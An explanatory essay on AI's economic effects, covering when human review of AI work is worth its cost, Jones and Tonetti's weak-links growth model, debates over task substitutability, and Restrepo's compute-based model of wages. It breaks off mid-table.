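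AI is still poor at judging some kinds of research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored close to chance and the third scored below it. Models have improved greatly at mathematics but not at this task, perhaps because developers have no quick, reliable measure of a good proposal to train them on. Agreement with experts is an imperfect standard, since experts can overrate ideas that later fail.

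People are still closely involved in AI research too. In October, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. If each of those changes took people as long as before, freeing them from the other 12% would let the lab make only about 14% more changes overall (1/0.88). In practice, AI also reduces the time people spend on the changes that still need them. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

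### The case for taking people out of decisions

Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at MIT Sloan, thinks many companies keep people in the loop out of habit. In *'No One Works Here' urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, an August 2026 extract from his book, he predicts that companies will fall behind if they insist on human approval for decisions a machine could already have made, such as those about price changes, supply routes and customers' questions. He argues that a person's hesitation in these cases delays the decision until a meeting without making anyone safer.

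His favourite comparison is automatic emergency braking, which can stop a car before the driver has noticed the danger. Requiring the driver's approval would defeat the purpose. He also blames hierarchy for delay. Companies created layers of managers to pass information up and decisions down, and the market may change before a decision comes back.

Cheek admits that automation makes things worse at first, because auditing a new AI agent can take longer than doing the work by hand. He calls this burden a "reliability tax". He expects the companies that succeed to persist until they can trust the agent to act alone. He would still keep people for decisions that need distinctively human abilities, and for those where delegating to AI could do harm even with safeguards.

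This argument is persuasive for small, frequent decisions that a company can reverse. The braking comparison is weaker than it seems, because braking is a narrow task that engineers can test thousands of times on a track. A company can't test an agent on next year's market that way. It may come to trust the agent because the agent is reliable, or only because nothing has gone wrong yet.

### Someone has to answer for the result

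Lawyers who use AI to draft legal memos are still responsible for them. Fortune (2025) describes junior lawyers who now check the AI's facts and edit its writing instead of writing the first draft. Senior lawyers often get the most from AI, because they can quickly tell whether an argument would work in front of a particular judge.

Accountability doesn't always require a person to approve each decision. A company can accept liability for everything its AI does and insure itself, as a carmaker does with brakes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that AI companies will increasingly sell results with a guarantee and hire experts where mistakes would cost them the most. Naming a responsible person who can't realistically check the work is worse than having no checker, because it falsely reassures customers and leaves that person to take the blame.

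### Rare mistakes that cost a fortune

An AI that makes good decisions on average may occasionally make a ruinous one. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital, an American broker, more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. A limit that stopped the software after unusual losses would have saved the firm, and a person could then have decided whether to restart it. People can therefore have a role even in fast decisions, such as pricing and trading, that seem to leave no room for them.

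People are bad at noticing rare mistakes. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. As AI improves, its errors become rarer, and human checkers will probably miss a larger share of them. Having someone approve thousands of routine decisions is therefore a poor defence against a disaster. It works better to have software stop unusual decisions and send them to a person who has time to think.

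### Where future experts would come from

Junior workers learn to judge work by doing it. If AI takes over their tasks, there may be too few experts later, even if the present ones are excellent checkers. In a simplified version of the model by Catalini and his co-authors, experience changes each year by

ΔS = T_m + T_sim − dS

where *T_m* is time spent on routine work, *T_sim* is time spent practising on simulated cases, and *d* is the rate at which experience is lost. If routine work falls by 80% and nobody adds any practice, experience eventually falls by 80% too. At the same pay, checking would then cost five times as much. With a loss rate of 10% a year, about half the experience would be gone after ten years, so a company could enjoy the savings for a long time before it noticed the shortage.

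There are early signs of this in software. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% of developers said reviews had become less of an opportunity for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Payroll records also show weaker employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. MIT Sloan suggests that people could use AI to practise, perhaps gaining years of experience in months, but this has yet to be shown. A company also has little reason to pay for training if the trainee may leave for a competitor.

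The shortage matters only if experts are still needed when it arrives. Chess programs don't need grandmasters to check their moves, and if medical diagnosis reaches that point within ten years, training fewer diagnosticians will have done little harm. Otherwise, hospitals will be short of experts who take ten years to train. Keeping some junior posts would insure against this, at an expense that is small compared with the harm of a shortage.

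### When a check is worth the wait

A check adds more than it costs when

q × d × L > (1 − q) × r × M + C

Here *q* is the chance that the AI's work is wrong, *d* is the chance that the checker finds and fixes the mistake, and *L* is the loss that fixing it prevents. On the other side, *r* is the chance that the checker spoils correct work, *M* is the resulting loss, and *C* is the cost of the checker's time and the delay.

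Suppose AI gets 2% of code changes wrong, reviewers never spoil a good change, and each review costs $50, including the wait.

| Change | Chance of catching a mistake | Loss from a mistake | Average saving per review | Worth $50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a button | 50% | $1,000 | $10 | No |
| Payment system | 50% | $100,000 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Payment system, reviewer barely looks | 2% | $100,000 | $40 | No |

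The AI is equally reliable in all three rows. Review is worthwhile when the possible loss is large and the reviewer has enough time and knowledge to prevent it. Giving the same reviewer ten times as many changes could make a worthwhile check worthless, and any company that lets reviews become approvals without comment runs this risk.

What people check can matter more than how much they check. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that would cause an incident. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. Reviewers would do far more good by studying the flagged changes closely than by skimming everything.

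A checker is also more useful when they know something the AI doesn't. A nurse may have seen that a patient can't swallow tablets, and a manager may know that a supplier is about to close. If the checker has only the same information as the AI and is less accurate, *r* can easily outweigh *d*, as it seems to have done in Merali's experiment. In that case, it may be better for the checker to send doubtful cases for a second opinion than to change the answers.

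The harm done by waiting varies between tasks as much as the harm done by a mistake. A second's delay makes an emergency brake useless, while a day's delay hardly matters to a legal memo due next week. When waiting does a lot of harm but mistakes are easy to undo, people can check afterwards, as Utah's physician does from the 101st patient. If a mistake would be permanent, though, a later check can only protect the next person.

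Companies rarely know *q* in advance, and it can change when a developer updates the model or customers start asking for something new. They can only find out by continuing to check some of the work. If a random sample of 300 decisions contains no serious mistakes, a company can be 95% confident that the rate of serious mistakes is below about 1%. A company that stops checking altogether will save money, but if the AI gets worse, it may not find out until customers complain.

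## How far can the tasks left to people hold back the economy?

If AI did nearly everything, the few tasks that people still did could limit how fast the whole economy grows, much as a slow reviewer holds up a team of programmers. Jones and Tonetti have built the most detailed model of this. If automation continues as it has in the past, growth in their model stays near its usual 2% a year for decades. If every machine improves as fast as computers have, growth passes 10% a year before 2040. The difference depends mostly on how soon machines take over the remaining tasks. Until they do, how much people gain depends on how well the economy can cope when too few of those tasks get done.

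### One faulty seal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold and leaked, though nearly everything else on the shuttle worked. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published his O-ring theory, in which a product's quality is found by multiplying the qualities of the tasks that go into it, so one task done badly spoils the ones done well. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat. If nine tasks each go right 99% of the time and a tenth goes right half the time, the product is sound about 46% of the time. Perfecting the other nine would raise that only to 50%.

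Gans and Goldfarb apply the theory to a worker with a fixed amount of time. A machine does a task at a fixed quality, while the quality of the worker's output depends on how long she spends on it. Suppose an architect has 12 hours for a project with four tasks. The quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and the project's value is the four qualities multiplied together. AI can do a task at quality 4.

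| Tasks AI does | Her hours on each remaining task | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 81 |
| 1 | 4 | 256 |
| 2 | 6 | 576 |
| 3 | 12 | 768 |
| 4 | none | 256 |

Handing over three tasks makes the project more than nine times as valuable, because AI does them better than she could in three hours each and she can spend all 12 hours on the fourth. Even an AI that did one task worse than she does, at quality 2, would raise the project's value from 81 to 128.

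If AI can't do the fourth task at all, the project is worth nothing without her, and she can ask for much more money. An AI that did it at quality 4 would not replace her, because she now does it at 12. But once AI reaches 12 on that task, the firm gets the same 768 without her.

Many forecasts estimate job losses from the share of a job's tasks that AI could do. By that measure, the architect is 75% exposed when her work is most valuable, so Gans and Goldfarb think such forecasts overstate displacement. They also find that firms may need to automate several tasks together, even when machines improve smoothly. Demirer and colleagues similarly find that steady improvements in AI can raise productivity unevenly when AI carries out a chain of neighbouring steps.

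### From one firm to the whole economy

An economy is more forgiving than a space shuttle. If there are too few electricians, people can put up with old wiring for longer and spend their money on something else. Jones and Tonetti allow for this with the production function

Y = Z × [Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where *Y* is total output, *Yᵢ* is the amount of task *i* that gets done, *αᵢ* is the task's weight and *Z* is general efficiency. (They use a continuous range of tasks, so their version has an integral in place of the sum.) People and machines can each do any task:

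Yᵢ = (machine productivity × machines) + (human productivity × people)

Both productivities differ from task to task, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, now applies to individual tasks instead of to intelligence and physical work. At zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, like one steering wheel per car. Between 0 and 1, more of one task can make up for some of a shortage of another. At 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of another.

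If two tasks are equally important, σ is 0.5, and people do 100 units of each, output is 100. Doubling only the first task raises output to 133, and multiplying it by ten raises output to 182. No amount of the first task can raise output above 200. With σ at 0.3, the value in the March 2026 draft, that limit would be 135.

### What infinitely productive AI would add

The same function shows what would happen if AI became infinitely good at some tasks and everything else stayed as it was. Leave *Z* aside and write *e* for (1 − σ)/σ, which is positive when σ is below 1. If AI's tasks produce *A* and all other tasks produce *R*, then

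Y^(−e) = aA^(−e) + rR^(−e)

where *a* and *r* are weights. When firms pay for each task what it adds to output, AI's tasks receive a share *s* = *a*(*A*/*Y*)^(−e) of all spending, and the other tasks receive 1 − *s* = *r*(*R*/*Y*)^(−e). As *A* grows without limit, *A*^(−e) shrinks to zero and leaves only the second term, which equals (1 − *s*)*Y*^(−e). Output therefore rises by a factor of

new Y / old Y = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

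When *s* is small, the gain is close to *s* × σ/(1 − σ). The table gives the increase in GDP for three sizes of *s*.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work (one third) | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of the economy | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Workers receive about two thirds of American GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, which gives their figure of one third. They report a gain of 18% at a σ of 0.3, although their formula gives 19.0%. According to Conversable Economist, Jones's summer 2026 article puts the gain from automating half of the economy's inputs at 19%, which matches a σ of 0.2.

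These gains look small for a machine with unlimited abilities, and at low values of σ they stay modest even when AI does almost everything. If 95% of the economy became infinitely productive, output would rise by a factor of 3.6 with σ at 0.3 and by a factor of 8,000 with σ at 0.75. Any such estimate therefore needs a justification for its value of σ.

### What happens to the people AI replaces

The formula holds the amount of all other work fixed, as if the accountants and programmers AI replaces did nothing else. Suppose they all retrain as nurses, builders and electricians, and become as good as the people already doing those jobs. Cognitive work is half of all human work in this example, so the number of people doing the rest would double. The results below come from the same production function, with the number of machines and the tasks they do unchanged.

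| | GDP (σ = 0.3) | Pay in the remaining jobs (σ = 0.3) | GDP (σ = 0.5) | Pay in the remaining jobs (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers find no other work | +19% | +78% | +50% | +125% |
| Displaced workers all retrain | +48% | −63% | +100% | no change |

Retraining is better for the economy but much worse for the nurses and electricians. A low σ makes their work valuable while few people can do it, and makes their pay fall steeply when more people can. Over several years, firms would build more machines for these workers to complement, and pay would partly recover. In the short run, though, people could be the economy's bottleneck and still be badly paid if enough of them can do the work.

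Benjamin Jones (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* that falling prices and the remaining bottlenecks could make automation good for workers. Falling prices would help everyone who buys the cheaper goods, including nurses, but they wouldn't stop nurses' wages from falling if many more people became nurses.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why some services keep getting more expensive compared with manufactured goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. A Beethoven string quartet still takes four players about as long to perform as it did in Beethoven's lifetime. Factory workers now produce far more per hour, and their wages have risen. Orchestras and hospitals have to raise pay too, or their staff will leave for other work, so their costs go up even though they produce no more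 per hour.

The disease also slows growth. Suppose an economy makes goods and provides care, and people want the two in fixed proportions. At first, half the workers make goods and half provide care. Productivity in making goods then rises by 4% a year, while productivity in care never changes.

| Year | Workers in care | Price of care compared with goods | Total output | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
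| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 2.0% |
| 25 | 73% | 2.7 | 1.45 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 88% | 7.1 | 1.75 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 98% | 51 | 1.96 | 0.1% |

Progress in making goods never slows down, but it matters less and less because fewer and fewer people work in goods production. Nobody gets poorer, and everyone can afford almost twice as much care as before. But output can never more than double, because even if making goods took no labor, only twice as many people would be available for care.

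Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even though slow-changing services have been part of the economy throughout. Jones and Tonetti argue that machines counteracted the drag from these services by steadily taking over some of their tasks.

### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much this contributed in American private business between 1950 and 2023. They start from total factor productivity, which is the output growth that remains after subtracting the contribution of additional workers and machines. It rose by 1.2% a year. They split it into two parts:

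productivity growth = baseline + (capital's share of income × machines' lead)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and any general improvement in efficiency. The lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. Multiplying a lead of 3.6 percentage points a year by a capital share of 0.35, then adding a baseline of −0.1%, gives a total of about 1.2% a year.

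The calculation excludes the effect of better education, which makes people's lack of progress less surprising. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today would probably not be much better than one in 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer.

Automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch to a machine when it costs the same as a person. Productivity rises later because the machine keeps improving at the task, whereas a person would not have. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then. This is because machines would have become extremely good at a third of the economy's tasks, but the other two thirds would have held it back.

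No government statistic measures the share of tasks that machines do, so the two economists had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different decades. They then averaged the answers. In private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did, compared with 4.2% in computer manufacturing.

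Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and their result depends heavily on it. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and nearly all of the growth could have come from other sources. The value of σ matters less, since freezing automation would still have eliminated at least 57% of the growth if σ were 0.1. The direction of their finding fits what most people would expect from the history of farming or manufacturing, but 87% is much too precise.

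The finding also gives reason to doubt that the gain from free software would be as small as 2%. That estimate assumes software becomes perfect at the tasks it already does but takes on no new ones. If most past growth came from using machines for more tasks, the main effect of cheap software would probably come from the tasks it took over next.

### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Firms spend part of their output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Their first simulation uses the past record of all private business. The second assumes that all machines improve as quickly as those in computer manufacturing, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

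The figures below are the ones Jones presented in May 2026.

| Simulation | Year | Growth a year | Income compared with steady 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past patterns continue | 2050 | 2.3% | 1.04 times |
| | 2075 | 2.6% | 1.15 times |
| | 2100 | 3.0% | 1.38 times |
| All machines improve like computers | 2030 | 7.3% | 1.5 times |
| | 2040 | 13.0% | 3.2 times |
| | 2050 | – | 23.5 times |

In the second simulation, growth keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite. The March draft put this at around 2060, and Jones's slightly faster figures from May imply an earlier date. No real economy can have infinite income, so something missing from the model, such as energy or land, would have to limit growth by then.

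The second simulation starts in 2020 with growth already above 4% and rising to about 6% by 2026, but actual growth has been much lower. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on national productivity growth still appeared small in mid-2026. The simulation is better read as showing how fast growth could rise once machines in general began to improve like computers, whenever that might be.

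Whether growth explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. If total output rises by 1%, firms do more research, and the resulting ideas eventually raise output per person by Φ%. When Φ is above 1, each round of growth sets off a bigger one. It is 2.06 in the computer simulation. When Φ is below 1, the rounds get smaller, and growth settles at

long-run growth = Φn / (1 − Φ)

where *n* is population growth. In the first simulation Φ is 0.95 and *n* is 1%, so growth eventually reaches 19% a year, though only after centuries. If Φ were 0.90 it would settle at 9%, and if it were slightly above 1 it would explode. Nobody can measure the return to research that accurately, which makes the model a poor guide to the very long run.

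Jones and Tonetti ran each simulation three ways: machines eventually take over every task, 3% of tasks always need people, or the share that needs people keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero. If past patterns continue, the three paths are almost identical for 75 years. After that, if 3% of tasks still need people, those tasks hold back the rest of the economy, an effect known as Baumol's disease. Growth then falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve.

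Weak links also slow the explosion. The full model takes about 40 years to reach infinity, whereas a simple equation with the same Φ and initial growth of 4.2% would take about 23 (1/(1.06 × 0.042)).

The estimates have changed from draft to draft. Jones and Tonetti put machines' lead over people at 5 points or more in January and 3 or more in March. The March draft gives 2060 as the date for a 13% gain in income, but its own growth rates imply about 2075. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the newest version, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), in November. The paper's subtitle still describes weak links as taming the growth explosion.

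Jones has a stake in the subject. He is on leave from Stanford and has been a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June, according to a note in the Chinese translation of his summer article, *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic approached him after he had finished the article, in which he suggests that growth could pass 5% a year if AI eventually removed nearly all the weak links.

### Is σ really that low?

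In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) complained that people who expected bottlenecks to prevent explosive growth rarely calculated how much growth the bottlenecks would allow. Jones and Tonetti have since done that calculation, and the debate is now about the numbers they chose, starting with σ.

No one has measured σ directly for tasks across an economy. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines when wages rise. Firms can respond by shifting the balance between tasks, which σ measures, or by automating another task. The studies capture both responses, so their estimates should be higher than σ. The estimate is 0.3 in one review of many studies, and 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7 in two recent papers. Jones and Tonetti used 0.3 in their March draft and 0.2 by July, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits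 to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical blog post.

If the estimates are upper limits, the higher ones are compatible with a σ of 0.2 or 0.3, but also with 0.5. At 0.5, automating all cognitive work would raise GDP by 50% instead of 19%. But the estimates make it hard to defend a σ above 1, where bottlenecks disappear.

The second piece of evidence is the falling share of income paid to computers. If σ were above 1, people would have bought enough extra computing as its price fell to raise that share. This evidence is more direct, but it covers computers that could do only certain things, and an AI that could do most office work might substitute for much more.

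The studies also mostly measure how firms respond within a few years, and people find more ways around a shortage when they have longer. A hospital short of nurses this year has to close beds, but over twenty years it could redesign its wards, treat more patients at home and help prevent some illnesses. If σ is 0.3 over five years and 0.75 over thirty, weak links would delay large gains from AI rather than prevent them.

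Jones and Tonetti would describe some of these changes differently. In their model, the list of tasks never changes, but people invent new ways to do them. Farmers first tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now use satellite-guided tractors. A better method raises productivity at the same task and leaves σ unchanged. This description fits the changes in how farmers till well, but some farmers have stopped tilling altogether and plant seeds straight into unploughed ground.

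ChatGPT's list could not show how often tasks become unnecessary, because the instructions asked only for tasks that people or machines did in 1950 and still do today. The list therefore makes old bottlenecks look more permanent than they were.

New goods can have the same effect. Baumol's quartet can't play faster, but recordings let it reach millions, and most listening is now to recordings. If human care and live teaching become very expensive, people may turn to products that need less human time. Jones and Tonetti report that adding new goods made the model much more complicated but left many of its predictions the same. They also point out that new tasks can hurt when tasks are complements, because each one adds another possible point of failure.

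Recordings let people hear music without a live performer, but healthcare, where a machine is often a poor replacement for a person, has taken a growing share of people's income. New goods seem likely to remove some bottlenecks and leave others in place, which would put the effective σ above 0.3 but well below 1.

### Could the remaining tasks run out sooner?

The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation. The blogger argues that σ stops mattering for human work once machines can do all the tasks that growth depends on, and expects AI to be better than people at these tasks by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that might need people for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class.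 The blogger thinks robots will be able to do any of these that growth requires.

By ChatGPT's estimates, people still did about 19% of tasks in 2023, and machines had been taking over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, people would still do 14% in 2040. For their share to fall to 1% by 2040, machines would have to take over more than 16% of the remaining tasks each year, about nine times the past rate. For it to fall that far by 2030, they would have to take over more than 34% each year.

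Automation could well go faster than it has in the past. Most of Jones and Tonetti's industry data end in 2017, before language models could do office work, and AI's abilities have grown very quickly since. But a task counts as automated only when firms use machines for it. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all in mid-2026, and robots are still too few and too unreliable to take over most physical work by 2030. A rate several times the past one seems plausible for office work, but much less plausible for care and construction.

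Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises how Jones and Tonetti model research. They assume a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, whereas companies would direct research at the bottlenecks because that is where they could earn the most. This objection is strong because scarce tasks are the most profitable ones to automate in Jones and Tonetti's own model. It is weaker where the law requires a person to do the task or customers want to deal with one.

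Coey also doubts that research will stay as hard as it has been. In the model, the stock of ideas, *Q*, grows according to

new ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^ϕ

where *R* is spending on research and *q* is a constant. Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1 and ϕ at −2, based on earlier studies. With those values, keeping ideas growing at the same percentage rate takes eight times as much research each time the stock doubles. AI could make it easier to find and combine earlier work, which would raise ϕ. If ϕ rose to −1, research would need to grow only fourfold, and with everything else unchanged, Φ in the slower simulation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4. Growth would then eventually explode even if machines otherwise improved no faster than in the past.

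He also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers can grow as fast as companies can build data centres. Machines in the model can already do any task if they are productive enough, so digital workers would be one more kind of machine. They would speed up growth only by taking on tasks that existing machines can't do.

His point about people and AI working together may matter more. In the model, computers never make people better at human tasks. People's productivity at those tasks grows by only 0.5% a year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. But a nurse can look after more patients if an AI system shows her which ones are getting worse. If tools like this raised people's productivity at the remaining tasks by 2% a year, growth would never fall below about 2%, even if those tasks always needed people.

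The last tasks may also be automated slowly. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that learn from data produced by the economy. When full automation is possible in the model, the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before. If it took 10 years to go from 20% to 10%, it might take 20 to reach 5% and 40 more to reach 2.5%. A few years of very fast automation would then be a poor guide to when the last tasks will be automated.

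Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. Better AI benchmarks would therefore resolve only part of the disagreement.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, yet they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable expectation. That is well below the 10–15% that Amodei has mentioned, but it would double the economy in about 15 years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

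## Could human work stop limiting growth altogether?

Human work would stop limiting growth if machines could do everything growth depends on and the supply of machines kept growing. In Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed*, this eventually happens, and output then grows with the supply of compute whether people work or not. Many objections to this conclusion are about how long it would take, but others, if they are right, mean it might never happen.

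### Two premises and two kinds of work

Restrepo, who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute, and that the total supply of compute will grow without limit. For physical work, he counts the energy that machines use as part of compute.

Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for the lack of a human even in therapy and care, where patients may want one. He doubts that anyone would insist on a human therapist if the alternative were an AI that matched the best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. Such an AI might be too expensive to be worth running, but its cost would be finite, and the premise requires only that.

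Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can grow forever only when the amount of that work, or the value of one more hour of it, also grows forever. His likely examples are producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed in quantity, and limited in value, while everything else grows. He suggests that this includes arts and crafts, literature, design, hospitality, customer support and judicial work, and perhaps academic economics. People would still want these things but wouldn't treat a smaller supply as a crisis. Novelists and designers could therefore keep working indefinitely without holding back growth. Both lists are illustrations, and Restrepo expects the boundary between the two kinds of work to depend on what people want in future.

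Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work because its price rises until automation is cheaper. Suppose only human engineers ran power stations, and their number stayed the same while the rest of the economy grew. An extra hour of engineering would become more and more valuable. The compute needed to replace that hour has a finite cost, so the hour would eventually be worth more than the compute, and power companies would start using AI. Engineers might keep working alongside it, but they would no longer limit the supply of electricity. The value of supplementary work may never rise that far, so some of it may still be done only by people.

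### From multiplying to adding

An invented economy shows how this changes wages. It has 100 people and two tasks, calculating and judging, and its output is

Y = √(calculating × judging)

Each person can do one unit of either task in a year. A computer needs one unit of compute for a unit of calculating. At first, no computer can judge. Once there is enough compute to do all the calculating, everyone judges, and output is

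Y = √(Q × L)

where *Q* is compute and *L* is the number of people. Because the formula multiplies the two, more compute makes each person more productive. If compute quadruples, output and wages both double.

Now suppose AI learns to judge, using four units of compute for each unit of judging. A person who judges saves four units of compute, so 100 people are worth 400 units, and the economy has the equivalent of *Q* + 4*L* units to divide between the tasks. The best division puts half into each, which gives (*Q* + 4*L*)/2 units of calculating and (*Q* + 4*L*)/8 units of judging. Output is then

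Y = √[(Q + 4L)/2 × (Q + 4L)/8] = (Q + 4L)/4

Compute and people now add to output separately. An extra unit of compute adds 0.25, and an extra person adds 1, however much compute there is. Restrepo proves that the same thing happens with any production function in which doubling every input doubles output. If all work is a bottleneck, output ends up as

Y = A(Q + Σ αL)

where *A* is what one more unit of compute adds to output and α is the compute each person saves in the work where they save the most.

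The table shows the invented economy as compute grows. AI can judge from the start, but using it to judge isn't worthwhile until there are more than 400 units of compute. The last column shows what people would earn if AI could never judge.

| Compute | Output | Wage | Labour share | Wage if AI can never judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
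| 4,000 | 1,100 | 1 | 9% | 3.2 |
| 40,000 | 10,100 | 1 | 1% | 10 |

The wage settles at 1 because a person saves four units of compute worth 0.25 each. No employer would pay more than that, and competition would stop them from paying less. If half the people stopped working, output would fall by 29% with 100 units of compute but by only 0.5% with 40,000 units. Restrepo's title refers to this small loss.

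The last two columns matter most to workers. With 40,000 units of compute, people would earn ten times as much if AI couldn't judge as they would if it could, although output would be only 2,000. People would need to own some of the compute to gain from AI that could judge. If they owned all of it in equal shares, each would receive 100 a year on top of the wage of 1. Restrepo mentions spreading this income through a universal payment or by treating compute as a public resource, like land.

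Technology never improves in this example. When Restrepo lets AI do scientific research too, discoveries make both compute and people more productive, and output grows at

output growth = compute growth × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. His equations imply that wages grow at compute growth × 1/β. If compute grew by 20% a year and β were 2, output would grow by 30% a year and wages by 10%. Workers would be getting richer quickly while their share of income still fell towards zero.

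### What happens to supplementary jobs

In Restrepo's model, people keep doing supplementary work, but their pay doesn't rise. So many people are available for these jobs that they earn less than the compute needed to replace them would cost. If they earned more, firms would automate the work.

Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated, and his theorem implies only that people may keep some supplementary work. Fortune (2026) overstated this when it summarised his argument as a prediction that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough.

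A job that AI can do cheaply isn't safe just because it's unimportant for growth. In the experiment with writers who imitated famous authors, fine-tuning a model and generating the raw text of a novel cost $81. If readers didn't care who wrote a book, $81 plus the cost of editing would be the most a publisher would pay for a novel in an existing style, and few novelists could live on that. Writing literature would remain a human job only if readers valued human authorship enough, or if good novels needed far more compute than that experiment used.

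### Why comparative advantage doesn't keep people essential

In the early nineteenth century, the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Each does best by specializing in what it gives up least to produce. An AI that was better than people at every task would still have to choose how to use its compute, so it seems that people should always keep some essential tasks. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss Restrepo's paper as a possible formal version of this argument. They mention a common comparison of people to ants, in which a much more capable being might still find it useful to trade with the ants.

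People in the invented economy have a comparative advantage in judging. They save four units of compute by judging and only one by calculating, so they always choose judging. With 4,000 units of compute, the economy needs 550 units of judging, and people supply 100. With 40,000, it needs 5,050, and people still supply 100. They can sell all the judging they do, but compute has to do most of it, so the cost of that compute sets the price. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's theory never required both sides to specialise.

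Comparative advantage guarantees people a wage above zero as long as compute is scarce, though not necessarily one they can live on. Working horses were still useful for some jobs after the tractor arrived, but many were no longer worth the cost of their feed.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. A group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If the economy is already making the best use of everyone, moving them there can't raise output, so they must already earn at least what they would produce in the zone. The argument fails if the zone also needs land or energy that data centre operators would pay more for. Restrepo answers that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, but that would be little help to a worker who owned no land.

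The comparison is also with an economy that has no compute, the first row of the table. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, doubt that workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. The invented economy supports their doubt, because a wage of 1 is twice what people earned with no computers but a tenth of what they would earn with plenty of computers that couldn't judge.

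### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Workers fare much worse in another model of the same transition. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computation they require and lets machines take over harder and harder ones. The tasks are complements, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, and the scenarios differ in how many very hard tasks there are.

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
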